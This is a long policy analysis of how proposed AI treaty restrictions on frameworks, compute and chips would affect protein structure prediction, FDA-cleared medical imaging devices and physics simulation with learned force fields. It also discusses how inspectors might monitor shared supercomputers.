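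At least two biology models that cannot hold a conversation or write software already exceed MIRI's proposed cap. Researchers could keep using the existing versions and train them further with up to 10²³ FLOP, but they would need an exemption to train a successor of the same size. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, also set stricter rules for biology. Its reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was 10²³ operations, as Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* notes, compared with 10²⁶ for other models.

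### The database and the laboratory

DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute have published more than 214 million predicted structures in a free database, according to *A structural and functional bioinformatics study of QTY-designed retinylidene proteins*. Each entry is a file of atom positions with confidence estimates that ordinary viewing software can open. Restrictions on frameworks or chips would not affect these files unless a government also ordered the database to close. The files would also help researchers study many proteins that are not in the database, because a newly discovered protein often resembles a known one.

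The database covers only part of what biologists want to know. One of the sequence collections that AlphaFold 2 searched has 2.2 billion entries, about ten times as many as the database. The database consists mainly of single chains, so it does not show how a new drug candidate fits into its target. It also lacks proteins that have not been designed yet.

Without prediction, researchers have to determine protein structures in the laboratory. In X-ray crystallography, the usual method, they grow a crystal of the protein and work out the positions of its atoms from how it scatters X-rays. In cryo-electron microscopy, they photograph many frozen copies of the protein and combine the images. The US operators of the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of solved structures, estimate that each structure costs roughly $100,000 on average. AlphaFold's free web server has allowed 30 predictions a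 day and returned them within minutes. Determining 30 structures in the laboratory would cost about $3 million, and few groups could pay that much or wait for the results.

Older computer methods are only a partial substitute for AlphaFold. The second-best method in 2020 had an error of 2.8 ångströms, but this understates the error to expect under a full ban, because leading programs of that time already used neural networks, which the ban would also remove.

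Some laboratory work will stay necessary whatever happens to the software. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* describes a version of AlphaFold 2 retrained without examples of proteins in their alternative shapes. The retrained model predicted 57 per cent of these shapes correctly, but it consistently failed on proteins that switch between completely different folds. AlphaFold 3 has a similar weakness. For one protein involved in drug research, it predicts the closed form whether or not a drug is attached, although the protein is open without the drug.

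The evidence that AlphaFold has increased research output is weaker than the evidence that it is accurate. Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) report in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* that decades of laboratory work had produced structures covering 17 per cent of the amino acids in human proteins before they ran AlphaFold on nearly all of those proteins. Laboratories also use predictions to interpret their own X-ray and microscope data, so prediction speeds up some of the experimental work they would fall back on without it. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that 17 per cent of biology preprints acknowledged using a language model, nearly as many as acknowledged specialised tools like AlphaFold. This shows that biologists use these tools, but not how many results they would have missed without them. In *Starting at Go*, the cell biologist James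 Rothman (2023) wrote that structure prediction had already accelerated many areas of chemistry, biology and medicine, but this was his judgement on the award of a major prize to AlphaFold's developers, and he did not measure the effect.

### What each restriction would stop

A full ban on general deep learning frameworks would leave biologists with the AlphaFold database and laboratory experiments. A skilled team could rewrite AlphaFold 2 in ordinary code, since it has only about 93 million parameters, but predictions would be slow without fast kernels for the triangle updates. Drug developers would lose more than other biologists, because much of their work concerns molecules that nobody has made yet. They would go back to docking programs and slow simulations, which would be even slower if the ban covered CUDA.

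A version freeze would harm structure prediction slowly. AlphaFold 2's parameters from 2021 still work, and no regular upgrade forces developers to retrain the model, whereas the weather model AIFS has to be retrained when IFS is upgraded. Researchers could train new models on newly solved structures with the last permitted release of PyTorch or JAX. But they would lose a source of speedups. OpenFold's attention kernels are based on FlashAttention, a general method that language models also use, and an agency that banned efficiency research would probably ban the next such method. It might also ban kernels that biologists write for themselves, since these reduce the compute needed for training too.

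Requiring a licence would change little for academic users of AlphaFold 3, who already depend on Google's permission and cannot train it. Open models such as OpenFold3 would lose their main advantage, which is that anyone, including a small biotechnology company, may download them. OpenFold's contributors came from universities, several small biotechnology companies, a volunteer group and a large drug maker, so a licence restricted to public institutions would have excluded many of them. A broader licence could include them, but the regulator would then have to check many small organisations whose work it might not understand.

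Limits on training and chips would not affect predictions, because one GPU is enough for most proteins. Further training on a few chips would also remain unrestricted. The November 2025 version of the treaty would be stricter for new structure models. OpenFold's 44 chips had 1,760 GB of memory, above that version's limit of 1,280 GB, so the cluster would need monitoring even though its speed was below the limit. The approved list of training methods would also delay any group that wanted to test a new kind of output stage at full size, as DeepMind did when it tested diffusion.

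Successors to ESM3 and Evo 2 would need an exemption from the cap itself. The web draft's mention of medical technology could cover a protein model for drug discovery more easily than a general model of DNA. Biological models also raise their own misuse concerns. Software that predicts how transmissible or drug-resistant a virus is, which Epoch AI singles out, could help someone make a more dangerous virus.

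## Medical imaging tools and approved devices

Software that analyses medical scans is harder to change than a weather model or a protein predictor, because a regulator authorises it in a particular form and expects it to stay largely the same. A restriction on deep learning frameworks would therefore affect devices already in use, devices in development and hospitals' own research in different ways.

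### Training a network to outline a tumour

Segmentation means marking which parts of a scan belong to an organ or a tumour. Radiotherapy teams need these outlines to aim the beam, and oncologists use them to check whether a tumour is shrinking.

A hospital with 200 CT scans on which doctors have outlined kidney tumours could start with nnU-Net, a free program written in PyTorch that sets up a segmentation network for the scans supplied. It uses an existing design, the U-Net of 2015, which shrinks the image in stages to capture the surroundings, such as where the kidney lies, and then enlarges it while copying fine detail from the earlier stages. *Automated Design of Deep Learning Methods for Biomedical Image Segmentation* (2019), by nnU-Net's developers, counted about 12,000 studies that cited the U-Net, many of which proposed refinements. Using a 2019 competition on kidney tumours, the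 developers argued that fitting the settings to the task matters more than the choice of refinement.

nnU-Net automates that fitting. As *Investigating Demographic Bias in Brain MRI Segmentation* (2025) describes the procedure, it prepares up to three configurations. One network works slice by slice, another works on the full three-dimensional image, and a cascade first makes a rough three-dimensional outline and then refines it. nnU-Net trains each configuration five times. With 200 scans, each of the five runs would leave out a different 40 and use them as a test, so that every scan serves as a test once. After 15 training runs, nnU-Net keeps the configuration or combination that did best.

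The training loss has two parts. Cross-entropy measures the error at each voxel (the three-dimensional version of a pixel) separately, which is a problem when the tumour is small. If 1,000 of a scan's 10 million voxels are tumour, a network that marks nothing still labels 99.99 per cent of them correctly. The second part, the Dice score, measures the overlap between the network's outline and the doctor's, so a network that marks nothing scores 0. The score is twice the number of voxels that both marked, divided by the number the network marked plus the number the doctor marked. If the doctor marked 1,000 voxels and the network marked 900, of which 760 were correct, the score is 2 × 760 / 1,900 = 0.8.

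Training an imaging model uses PyTorch's tensors, kernels and automatic differentiation, but it doesn't need a large cluster. Many medical researchers also use MONAI, a PyTorch-based toolkit that reads hospital file formats and supplies ready-made networks and loss functions for scans. *MONAI* (2022) lists the US National Cancer Institute and the British charity Wellcome among its funders. Public and charitable money therefore helps pay for MONAI, while PyTorch itself depends mostly on technology companies.

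### Running the finished model without PyTorch

A manufacturer can build this network into a product without including PyTorch. During export, PyTorch records the operations that the network performs on a sample scan and writes them to a file, together with the trained parameters. The file, often in the ONNX format, lists instructions such as "apply these 32 filters, then replace negative numbers with zero" and contains no training code.

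A separate program called an inference engine then reads the file, merges neighbouring operations and chooses a kernel for each one. Microsoft's ONNX Runtime runs on ordinary processors and GPUs, whereas NVIDIA's TensorRT needs an NVIDIA GPU. This makes the product smaller and gives the manufacturer fewer components to keep secure.

Export usually covers only the network, so the manufacturer has to rewrite the processing steps before and after it. Mistakes in those steps can matter more than the choice of engine. For example, a tumour 30 mm across spans 30 voxels in a scan with 1 mm voxels but only 20 in a scan with 1.5 mm voxels. If the researchers trained the network on 1 mm voxels and the product skips the resizing step, a tumour in the 1.5 mm scan will be a third too small across in the network's input.

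An exported model would still run under a ban on frameworks if the ban didn't cover inference engines. It would also need kernels, so a ban that extended to CUDA would stop the GPU version. Some manufacturers ship PyTorch inside their products, but the US list of authorised devices doesn't record each device's software, so it doesn't show how many do.

### How many devices the FDA has authorised

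According to *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had 1,614 AI-enabled devices on its list in September 2026. The FDA's update for the end of 2025 had listed 1,451. Radiology accounted for 1,230 of the 1,614 devices, or 76 per cent, and cardiovascular devices came second with 154. None of the devices used generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and image generators, so nearly all of this market is narrow AI.

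The count is incomplete. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) notes that the newest decision on the September list dates from 29 June, and that the FDA finds devices by searching public summaries for AI-related terms, which misses some. The list also doesn't show how many hospitals use each device. A review of entries up to the end of 2025, which its lead author's company publicised in GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), found that 502 of 740 companies had only one device on the list. A company with one listed device may have few engineers to spare for replacing a framework.

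Mesko counts 1,553 devices cleared through the FDA's 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Another 21 went through premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence. For most of these devices, the FDA has therefore checked that they work about as well as an earlier product but hasn't required proof that patients do better.

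### Replacing a library inside an authorised device

The FDA generally requires another submission when a manufacturer needs to change a device, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). For a 510(k) device, the regulations require one if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A manufacturer that concludes the change could not have such an effect must still test the changed software and record its reasoning.

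Suppose a company received clearance in 2022 for a tool that outlines kidney tumours and contains a PyTorch release from that year. PyTorch's maintainers mostly fix recent releases. In 2026 a researcher discovers that an attacker could use a malicious file to take over any computer running the old release. Under a 2022 law, makers of devices that can connect to the internet must have a plan for finding and fixing such weaknesses in reasonable time, so the company can't ignore the discovery.

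If the tool only opens the model file that came with it, an attacker may be unable to reach the flaw, and the company could document this and change nothing. The company could also copy the fix into the old release, which PyTorch's licence allows. The lasting solution is to move to a current release or to an inference engine.

Such a move leaves the parameters unchanged but may change the outlines. Different kernels add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. A voxel with a tumour probability of 0.5001 can drop to 0.4999 and fall outside the outline. New default settings for resizing images can have larger effects. So the company runs the old and new versions on the same 300 stored scans. It decides beforehand that the average Dice score may fall by at most 0.005 and that no tumour's measured volume may change by more than 2 per cent. It also checks speed, memory use and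 what happens when the chip fails.

If the average score goes from 0.850 to 0.849 and the largest volume change is 1 per cent, the company can record the result and release the update. But if tumours measure 6 per cent smaller on one make of scanner, a doctor might mistake the change for a response to treatment. The company would then have to correct the software or ask the FDA to clear the new version.

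The median clearance time for a Traditional 510(k) was 170.5 days, according to *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares such submissions. The median for a Special 510(k), a shorter route for changes to a manufacturer's own device, was 29 days.

With a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer can avoid the new submission. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make and how it will assess each one, and the FDA reviews it together with the device. According to the Congressional Research Service, later changes that follow the plan need no further submission, provided the device remains safe and effective. A plan could in principle cover a move to a new inference engine and state the limits on Dice score and volume. Few devices have such plans. Innolitics found references to them in 12 of the 86 authorisations in the second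 quarter of 2026. A plan also helps only with changes the manufacturer foresaw, and few manufacturers would have foreseen a ban on PyTorch.

### The Swedish breast screening trial

The best evidence that an imaging device helps patients comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's national breast screening programme. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson reported its final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram.

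AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* describes a study in which a commercial program scored each mammogram in the AI group from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and highlighted suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result but before the next round, or within two years of a woman's final screening. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This is the 12 per cent drop in AusDoc's headline, but the trial was designed to test whether AI was no worse, and it showed only that. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates amount to roughly 82 cancers with AI and 93 without. Chance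 alone would often produce a gap of 11 between counts this size.

The evidence for better detection is stronger. epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening* reports that screening caught 80.5 per cent of cancers in the AI group and 73.8 per cent in the standard double reading group, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups, so AI did not raise the share of healthy women called back.

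It is uncertain how much the extra detection with AI helped patients. If the 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group were the 19.5 per cent that screening missed, then screening found about 6.4 per 1,000, compared with about 5.0 in the other group by the same calculation. The AI group therefore had about 1.4 more cancers found at screening per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Some of the remaining 1.2 would have been found at a later screening, when treatment might have been harder. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they did not need. AusDoc reports that the AI group had 27 per cent fewer aggressive interval cancers and 21 per cent fewer large tumours, which suggests that at least part of the extra detection was useful. The trial did not measure deaths.

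Trials like MASAI are also rare. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 of the devices the FDA had cleared by December 2025 to registered prospective trials, and only three to tests of outcomes such as death or readmission. In radiology, the share with a prospective trial was 1 per cent, according to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits*. For most imaging devices, then, nobody knows how much patients would lose if the device disappeared, and the loss could be small.

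### Human readers as the fallback

Radiologists could go back to reading scans without these devices, but mammography screening would take more of their time. In the Swedish trial, AI cut the number of readings by 44 per cent, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*. A programme that screens 100,000 women a year needs 200,000 readings with two radiologists per mammogram and about 112,000 with AI support, so returning to double reading would add about 88,000. If a radiologist reads 50 mammograms an hour, this is 1,760 hours a year, or about one full-time reader.

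Adding one reader per 100,000 women is manageable where radiologists are available. But training a radiologist takes around a decade from the start of medical school, and radiologists also perform biopsies and read other scans. The trial's researchers argued for AI partly because health workers are in short supply, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. In the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, dropping AI would not change the number of readers needed, but some cancers might go unnoticed for longer.

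For segmentation, doctors or radiographers can fall back on drawing outlines by hand or correcting the output of older programs that fit a labelled template to the patient's scan. Both take longer than checking a good automatic outline, so a busy department might measure fewer tumours.

### What each restriction would do to devices and research

| Restriction | Devices in use | New devices | Hospital research |
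|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | Exported models continue if the ban spares inference engines; devices containing PyTorch stop | No legal way to train them | Limited to running finished models |
| Version freeze | Continue, but security fixes become difficult | Continue on the last release and the chips it supports | Continues on the same terms |
| Licensed use | Manufacturers need a licence, and hospitals may too | Start-ups must obtain a licence before they have a product | Easier for university hospitals than for small clinics |
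| Training and chip limits | Continue, though a large hospital's chips might count as a cluster | Most training stays far below the thresholds | Mostly unaffected |

The effects of a full ban would depend heavily on how long manufacturers had to comply. If half of the 1,614 listed devices contained a banned framework and each needed a new clearance, the FDA would receive about 800 extra submissions. At its recent pace of 86 authorisations a quarter, it would need more than two years to review them, even if it reviewed nothing else. The real delay would probably be shorter, because many conversions would pass a comparison test and need no submission. But a deadline of 120 days, which MIRI's draft allows for moving chips, would be shorter than the median Traditional review. Hospitals would then have to switch off working devices while manufacturers waited for clearance.

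A strict version freeze would stop some manufacturers from fixing security weaknesses in the frameworks their devices use, even though US law would require those fixes. Authorised devices do sometimes need repairs. IntuitionLabs cites a review of 691 devices in which 5.8 per cent were eventually recalled, mostly because of software defects, though the review doesn't attribute those defects to frameworks. A lenient freeze that allowed bug fixes would remove this conflict with the law.

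Licensing would be simplest for devices on the market, because their manufacturers already register with the FDA and a licensing body could use that register. The burden would fall on companies that don't have a device yet. Hospitals would also need a rule on whether running a licensed manufacturer's product counts as using a framework. If it did, each hospital would need its own licence to keep its scanners' software running.

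### How far MIRI's medical carve-out would help

Both MIRI versions allow medical technology to be exempted from the training limits, but ordinary imaging work would rarely need an exemption. If each of nnU-Net's 15 training runs took two days on one A100 chip, all 15 together would use at most 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a tenth of the 10²² reporting threshold.

The exemption would matter for larger models, such as a general one trained on millions of scans from many hospitals. Even with an exemption, patient data could be a problem, because the agency's staff normally get supervised access to everything used in training. Scher and colleagues list personal health information among the contents they want to protect, and they propose logging who sees the data and barring inspectors from taking storage devices away. The exemption clause leaves unclear whether inspectors would have this access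 to exempt medical runs. Hospitals might refuse to share scans if foreign inspectors could look at them, even if the treaty protected the files from copying.

The larger gap is in the chip rules, because the exemption applies only to training. The November 2025 paper counts chips as one cluster if they are physically close together, and its limit of 1,280 GB applies to their combined memory. A hospital with 54 workstations and scanners in one building, each with a 24 GB GPU, would have 1,296 GB. On a literal reading, it would own a covered cluster and would have to move the chips to a declared facility or have its own building declared. This is almost certainly unintended, since the paper's stated aim is to cover equipment that could train dangerous models. The web draft, which counts only speed, would probably not cover such a hospital.

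Repairs would raise a smaller problem. The paper would require 14 days' notice and approval for any transfer of AI chips, which is a long time for a scanner with a failed GPU to be out of use. Scher and colleagues presume approval for ordinary sales between countries in the agreement, and they let owners report an emergency transfer afterwards if it was for safety. A broken scanner should qualify, but the text doesn't mention medical equipment. An exemption for chips inside authorised medical devices, with a register of their locations, would solve both the counting problem and the repair problem.

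No medical exemption in either version of the treaty covers maintaining PyTorch. A company could have full permission to train a tumour model while nobody was allowed to fix the framework it used. To protect medical devices, the treaty would have to permit security fixes and support for replacement chips in the general frameworks, even though most users of those fixes would have nothing to do with medicine.

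## Physics simulation with learned force fields and differentiable solvers

Most neural networks that simulate atoms need automatic differentiation every time they run, because the simulation uses derivatives to calculate forces, whereas a network that outlines tumours needs it only during training. However, many widely used simulation programs don't need a deep learning framework.

Molecular dynamics simulates how individual atoms move. The program calculates the force on each atom, divides it by the atom's mass to get an acceleration, moves every atom slightly and repeats. Each step usually covers about one femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second), because the fastest chemical bonds vibrate about once every ten femtoseconds. Simulating one nanosecond therefore takes about a million steps.

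The most reliable general way to get the forces is to calculate how the electrons are distributed around the atoms. Density functional theory (DFT), the usual quantum method, takes roughly eight times as long when the number of atoms doubles. If one calculation for 100 atoms took a minute, simulating a nanosecond, which requires about a million such calculations, would take nearly two years. The same simulation with 1,000 atoms would take a thousand times as long. Researchers who rely on DFT alone can therefore simulate only small systems for very short times.

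### How a learned force field calculates forces

A learned force field is a neural network trained on DFT results to predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms. One public training set, OMat24, holds more than 110 million DFT calculations, according to *Comparing fine-tuning strategies of MACE machine learning force field* (2025).

MACE is a typical design, described in *Cross Learning between Electronic Structure Theories* (Batatia, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The network starts with a list of numbers for each atom that represents its element. For each atom, it then gathers information about the neighbours within a fixed distance, including their directions. After two such rounds, it assigns an energy to each atom and adds the energies up. Because each atom's energy depends only on nearby atoms, doubling the number of atoms roughly doubles the computation.

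The force on an atom is the rate at which the energy falls as the atom moves. Suppose a tiny model gives two atoms at distance r an energy of a(r − 1)², where a is a learned parameter equal to 3. At r = 1.2, the derivative of the energy with respect to r is 2 × 3 × 0.2 = 1.2. The force is minus that derivative, −1.2, so the atoms pull together. In a real network, one backward pass gives the forces on all the atoms.

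Training needs a second derivative. If DFT gives a force of −1.6 for the same two atoms, *a* has to rise from 3 to 4. To find this, the framework must calculate how the force, already a derivative, changes with *a*. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, report that this doubles the computation and memory needed for training. The software that splits language models across many chips could not handle these second derivatives, so they wrote their own, Janus, to work with PyTorch.

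DeePMD-kit, another widely used package, originally ran only on TensorFlow. In *DeePMD-kit v3*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added PyTorch, JAX and PaddlePaddle, a framework from the Chinese company Baidu. Users can convert a model between frameworks with a single command, and the developers test that each framework gives the same results. In their benchmarks on water, no framework was fastest for every model. DeePMD-kit is unusually well protected against the loss of one framework, but not completely. For example, its JAX models use TensorFlow's C++ library when they run inside a simulation program.

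DeePMD-kit also has a reference version that uses only NumPy, a basic Python array library, but it cannot calculate derivatives or use GPUs. A user could still estimate forces by moving one atom at a time in each of three directions and recalculating the energy after each move. For 1,000 atoms, each time step would take 3,001 energy calculations instead of one forward and one backward pass.

### Accuracy, speed and system size

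A learned force field is usually only as accurate as the quantum method used to generate its training data. Batatia and colleagues tested MACE-MH-1, a general-purpose version of MACE, on 150 strained shapes of three biological and drug molecules. Its average error, measured against a more exact quantum method, was 4.80 kilocalories per mole. The error was 4.91 for PBE, the type of density functional theory (DFT) used to generate most of its training data. It was 0.83 for a MACE model trained on 100 million results from a more accurate type of DFT.

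Accuracy also varies a lot between substances. On the relative energies of different forms of ice, MACE-MH-1 had an average error of 11 thousandths of an electronvolt, while the smaller version of UMA, a general model from Meta, had an average error of 311 thousandths. The MACE developers ran this comparison, and UMA did better on several other tests. A scientist simulating a new material therefore has to check the model against some DFT results first, and often has to train it further.

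Speed depends heavily on the size of the network. *Accurate and Efficient Interatomic Potentials for Dislocations in InP* (2026) compares force fields for the semiconductor indium phosphide, including a classical one that uses a fixed formula with a few fitted constants. *Isothermal–Isobaric Molecular Dynamics with a Foundation Interatomic Potential in LAMMPS* (Yan and Huerta, 2026) measures the speed of UMA on larger systems. The table converts the speeds to steps per day. The hardware differs between rows, so only the first two are directly comparable.

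| Force field | Atoms | Hardware | Steps per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical formula for indium phosphide | 216 | One processor or GPU | 25.4 million |
| MACE, trained for indium phosphide | 216 | One processor or GPU | 1.56 million |
| UMA in FP64 | 2,000 | One H200 | 390,000 |
| UMA in FP64 | 8,000 | Four A100s | 210,000 |
| UMA in FP64 | 47,000 | Eight H200s | 150,000 |

At 150,000 steps a day, simulating a nanosecond takes almost a week. Yan and Huerta consider such speeds fast enough to find the spacing of atoms in a crystal, but too slow to study how atoms gradually spread through a material.

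Smaller networks trained for one material can handle far more atoms. Yan and Huerta list earlier records of 100 million atoms with DeePMD-kit's type of model and 20 billion carbon atoms with SNAP, a simpler model. In a test on a battery material, *A Perspective on Training Machine Learning Force Fields for Solid-State Electrolyte Materials* (2026) found that NEP, a small network, ran 10 to 100 times faster than MACE, a larger one. An older GPU, the V100, could hold tens of millions of atoms with NEP but only about 10,000 with MACE. MACE's errors were ten times smaller, but both networks gave similar results for how fast ions moved.

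### GROMACS and LAMMPS without a framework

Biologists often use GROMACS to simulate proteins, and LAMMPS is common in materials science. In ordinary use, these conventional simulation programs treat bonds roughly as springs and add formulas for electric charge and for the attraction and repulsion between nearby atoms. Programmers worked out the derivatives of these formulas by hand, so neither program needs PyTorch or JAX. Both can run on ordinary processors, but they run much faster on GPUs, which they need CUDA or an equivalent to use.

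Classical force fields are a good fallback for only some questions. Many fix in advance which atoms are bonded, so they cannot describe bonds breaking or forming, as happens when a battery electrolyte reacts with an electrode. Researchers also have to fit new constants for new combinations of elements. Yan and Huerta ran a single UMA model on table salt, a platinum–ruthenium alloy and a nitride of five metals without refitting, and they know of no classical force field that covers all three.

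LAMMPS can also load a learned force field, but it then needs the software that the force field depends on. Yan and Huerta connected UMA to LAMMPS through LibTorch, the C++ version of PyTorch. Unlike a hospital's exported imaging model, this setup cannot easily run without PyTorch, because LibTorch also runs the backward pass that produces the forces.

Learned force fields are easier to run without GPUs than without a framework. *Challenging Atomistic Foundation Models on Disordered Carbons* (2026) describes MACE simulations on 1,024 CPU cores of ARCHER2, a British national supercomputer. They took about 4.5 hours for 216 atoms and 10 hours for 1,728. Measurements in *Overcoming speed-accuracy trade-offs with medium-sized interatomic potentials* (2026) imply that, for one small network, an H100 GPU is about as fast as 98 CPU cores, fewer than the 112 in two 56-core processors. Larger networks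 probably slow down more without a GPU, because they involve more of the matrix arithmetic that GPUs do best.

### TORAX, a fusion simulator written in JAX

A framework can also be essential to a simulator built mainly on known physics. TORAX, which Google DeepMind wrote in JAX, simulates the plasma in a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine that holds this hot, electrically charged gas in a magnetic field so that atomic nuclei can fuse (Citrin, Goodfellow and colleagues, *TORAX*, 2024). It calculates how ion temperature, electron temperature and density, and electric current change between the plasma's centre and its edge.

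One of the solvers TORAX offers for advancing the simulation in time is Newton's method, which uses derivatives. Suppose one region of plasma starts at a temperature of 10 units and loses heat in proportion to the square of its new temperature T, so T + 0.01T² = 10. Simple rearrangement doesn't isolate T, so the program starts with a guess of 10. The left side is then 11, which is 1 too high, and its derivative is 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.2. Lowering the guess by 1 / 1.2 gives 9.17, close to the exact answer of 9.16.

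A TORAX simulation with 25 regions and three quantities in each has 75 unknowns, and each of its 75 equations can depend on all of them. Each correction can therefore require up to 5,625 derivatives, which JAX calculates automatically. TORAX can also replace a slow turbulence calculation with a neural network, and JAX differentiates through that as well. Users can then follow the derivatives to search for the heating schedule that would give the best plasma.

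If fusion researchers lost JAX, they could fall back on RAPTOR, an older simulator that also supplies derivatives. Its developers coded the derivatives by hand, so adding a new physics model takes more work. Citrin and colleagues checked TORAX against RAPTOR and found that the two agreed. Other established codes, written in Fortran or MATLAB, can take hours or days to run detailed simulations, and most provide no derivatives. Newer projects have begun to use TORAX as a reference. For example, *TokaGrad* (2026) checked its own differentiable simulator against TORAX in a simplified case.

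### A national supercomputer in H100-equivalents

Conventional simulations, learned force fields and AI training often run on the same machine. Zhou and colleagues trained a force field on one such machine, China's New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer (CNIS), and published its specifications. It has 5,632 nodes with eight accelerator chips each, for a total of 45,056 chips. Each chip can perform 470 trillion FP16 operations per second, compared with 990 trillion for an H100. The whole machine therefore equals about 21,400 H100s, more than 1,300 times MIRI's cluster limit of 16.

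This conversion understates the machine's value for conventional science. Each chip performs 32.7 trillion FP64 operations per second, almost as many as an H200's 34 trillion, so for work that needs FP64, CNIS is equivalent to about 43,000 H200s.

Zhou and colleagues also trained on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen built from Arm-based processors without separate accelerators. Its 40,960 processors each perform 120.6 trillion FP32 operations per second. LineShine equals about 10,000 H100s by the alternative measure in the If Anyone Builds It treaty draft, which multiplies speed by the number of bits. It reached 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, slightly more than CNIS, while training a network with 11.5 billion parameters. This supports MIRI's decision to list "every supercomputer" as a covered cluster, since a rule that applied only to GPUs would have missed LineShine.

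### Numerical precision as a test for AI

MIRI's draft would let its agency restrict numerical precision to tell AI from other work. The idea has some basis, because language-model developers often train in FP16 or FP8, while simulations usually need more digits. In FP32, for example, adding 0.000001 to 100 gives exactly 100, so a program that adds many tiny movements to an atom's position can lose them all. Yan and Huerta cite a report that the molecular dynamics program AMBER produced physically impossible motion in some simulations when it did all its arithmetic in FP32. They also cite an FP32 GPU program in which total energy drifted by about 0.1 per cent every ten million steps.

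| Precision | Typical work |
|---|---|
| FP64 | Yan and Huerta's UMA simulations; conventional simulations, mainly on ordinary processors |
| FP32 arithmetic with more exact sums | GROMACS and AMBER on GPUs |
| FP32 | Training learned force fields; many simulations with them |
| FP16 and FP8 | Training and running language models |

Learned force fields are hard to classify. They are neural networks, so the draft's definition of AI covers them, but Zhou and colleagues say they must be trained in FP32 for simulations to be stable. Even so, their own training run used some FP16 to compress data sent between chips. UMA can run in either FP32 or FP64.

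An agency could disable fast arithmetic below FP32. GROMACS and most force-field work would continue almost unchanged, while language-model training on a CNIS chip would lose about six-sevenths of its top speed. But CNIS is large enough that it could still complete a banned training run. Zhou and colleagues reached 1.05 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second on it in FP32, and at that rate a developer would pass MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in 11 days. MIRI's draft converts operations to FP16-equivalents, so each FP32 operation would presumably count twice and the developer would reach the cap in under six days.

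Allowing only FP64 would be more restrictive and would harm science more. GROMACS would lose its normal GPU mode, and force fields would have to run in FP64 or not at all. The protection would depend on the chip, since an A100 is 32 times slower in FP64 than in FP16 but a CNIS chip is only 14 times slower. At half its top FP64 speed, CNIS could still perform 10²⁴ operations in about 16 days.

Precision limits can therefore slow AI training on a large machine, but they can't replace inspection. The precision a job uses is more useful as evidence. If a centre declares that a job is a conventional simulation but its chips spend most of their time on FP16 matrix multiplication, inspectors have a good reason to look closer.

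### Monitoring, separate hardware and slower connections

Inspectors would find learned force fields harder to classify than GROMACS. In Yan and Huerta's test with 22,000 atoms, the backward pass took about half of each time step. From outside, such a job can look like training, because it loads PyTorch's libraries, runs a network forwards and backwards and exchanges data between chips. Unlike in training, the parameters never change. To confirm this, inspectors would have to see the program or rerun part of it. The If Anyone Builds It draft includes rerunning declared work at the agency's own facility among its methods.

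Separating AI chips from other hardware would be simple in principle for CNIS. Its ordinary processors mainly support the accelerators, so the draft would probably count them as ancillary and let them stay. But many centres also run large groups of ordinary processors beside their GPUs. A materials scientist might do DFT calculations on the processors, train a force field on the GPUs and then simulate on both, using the same storage throughout. If the processors and GPUs were in separate facilities, the data would have to be copied back and forth. On LineShine, AI chips can't be separated from other hardware because the same processors do every kind of work.

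Limits on connection speed would slow large simulations most. LAMMPS usually gives each chip a block of space to simulate, and at every step the chips exchange the positions of atoms near the borders. Each CNIS node can send data at 1,600 gigabits per second. The draft treats separate servers as one network if they are connected at more than 25 gigabits per second. If an agency capped connections at that speed, a node would lose 98 per cent of its bandwidth. When Yan and Huerta used ordinary network software instead of the fast network between two Intel nodes, each UMA step took 2.8 times as long. A classical simulation could slow down more, because each step takes less computing and the chips would spend a larger share of their time waiting for data.

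Learned force fields like UMA would lose less. Yan and Huerta found that adding a second node let them simulate more atoms but did not speed up each step, so most users would run each simulation on a single node anyway. An eight-chip H200 node falls under the web draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents and, with 1,128 GB of memory, under the 1,280 GB limit in MIRI's November 2025 paper. A laboratory with one of these nodes could simulate 47,000 atoms without being monitored, provided it had no other chips in the building.

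MIRI responds to concerns about shared machines by arguing that monitoring allows them to keep running. The alternative would be to switch off or destroy the chips, which MIRI rejects because it wants people to keep the benefits. The agency could also adapt its checks to each site, according to how likely the machine is to do AI work and how sensitive that work is. This is a reasonable answer for a centre that runs mostly GROMACS and climate models. Supercomputer users already submit jobs through a central queue, so inspectors could review the queue's records and rerun a sample of the jobs, and the centre could keep its fast connections.

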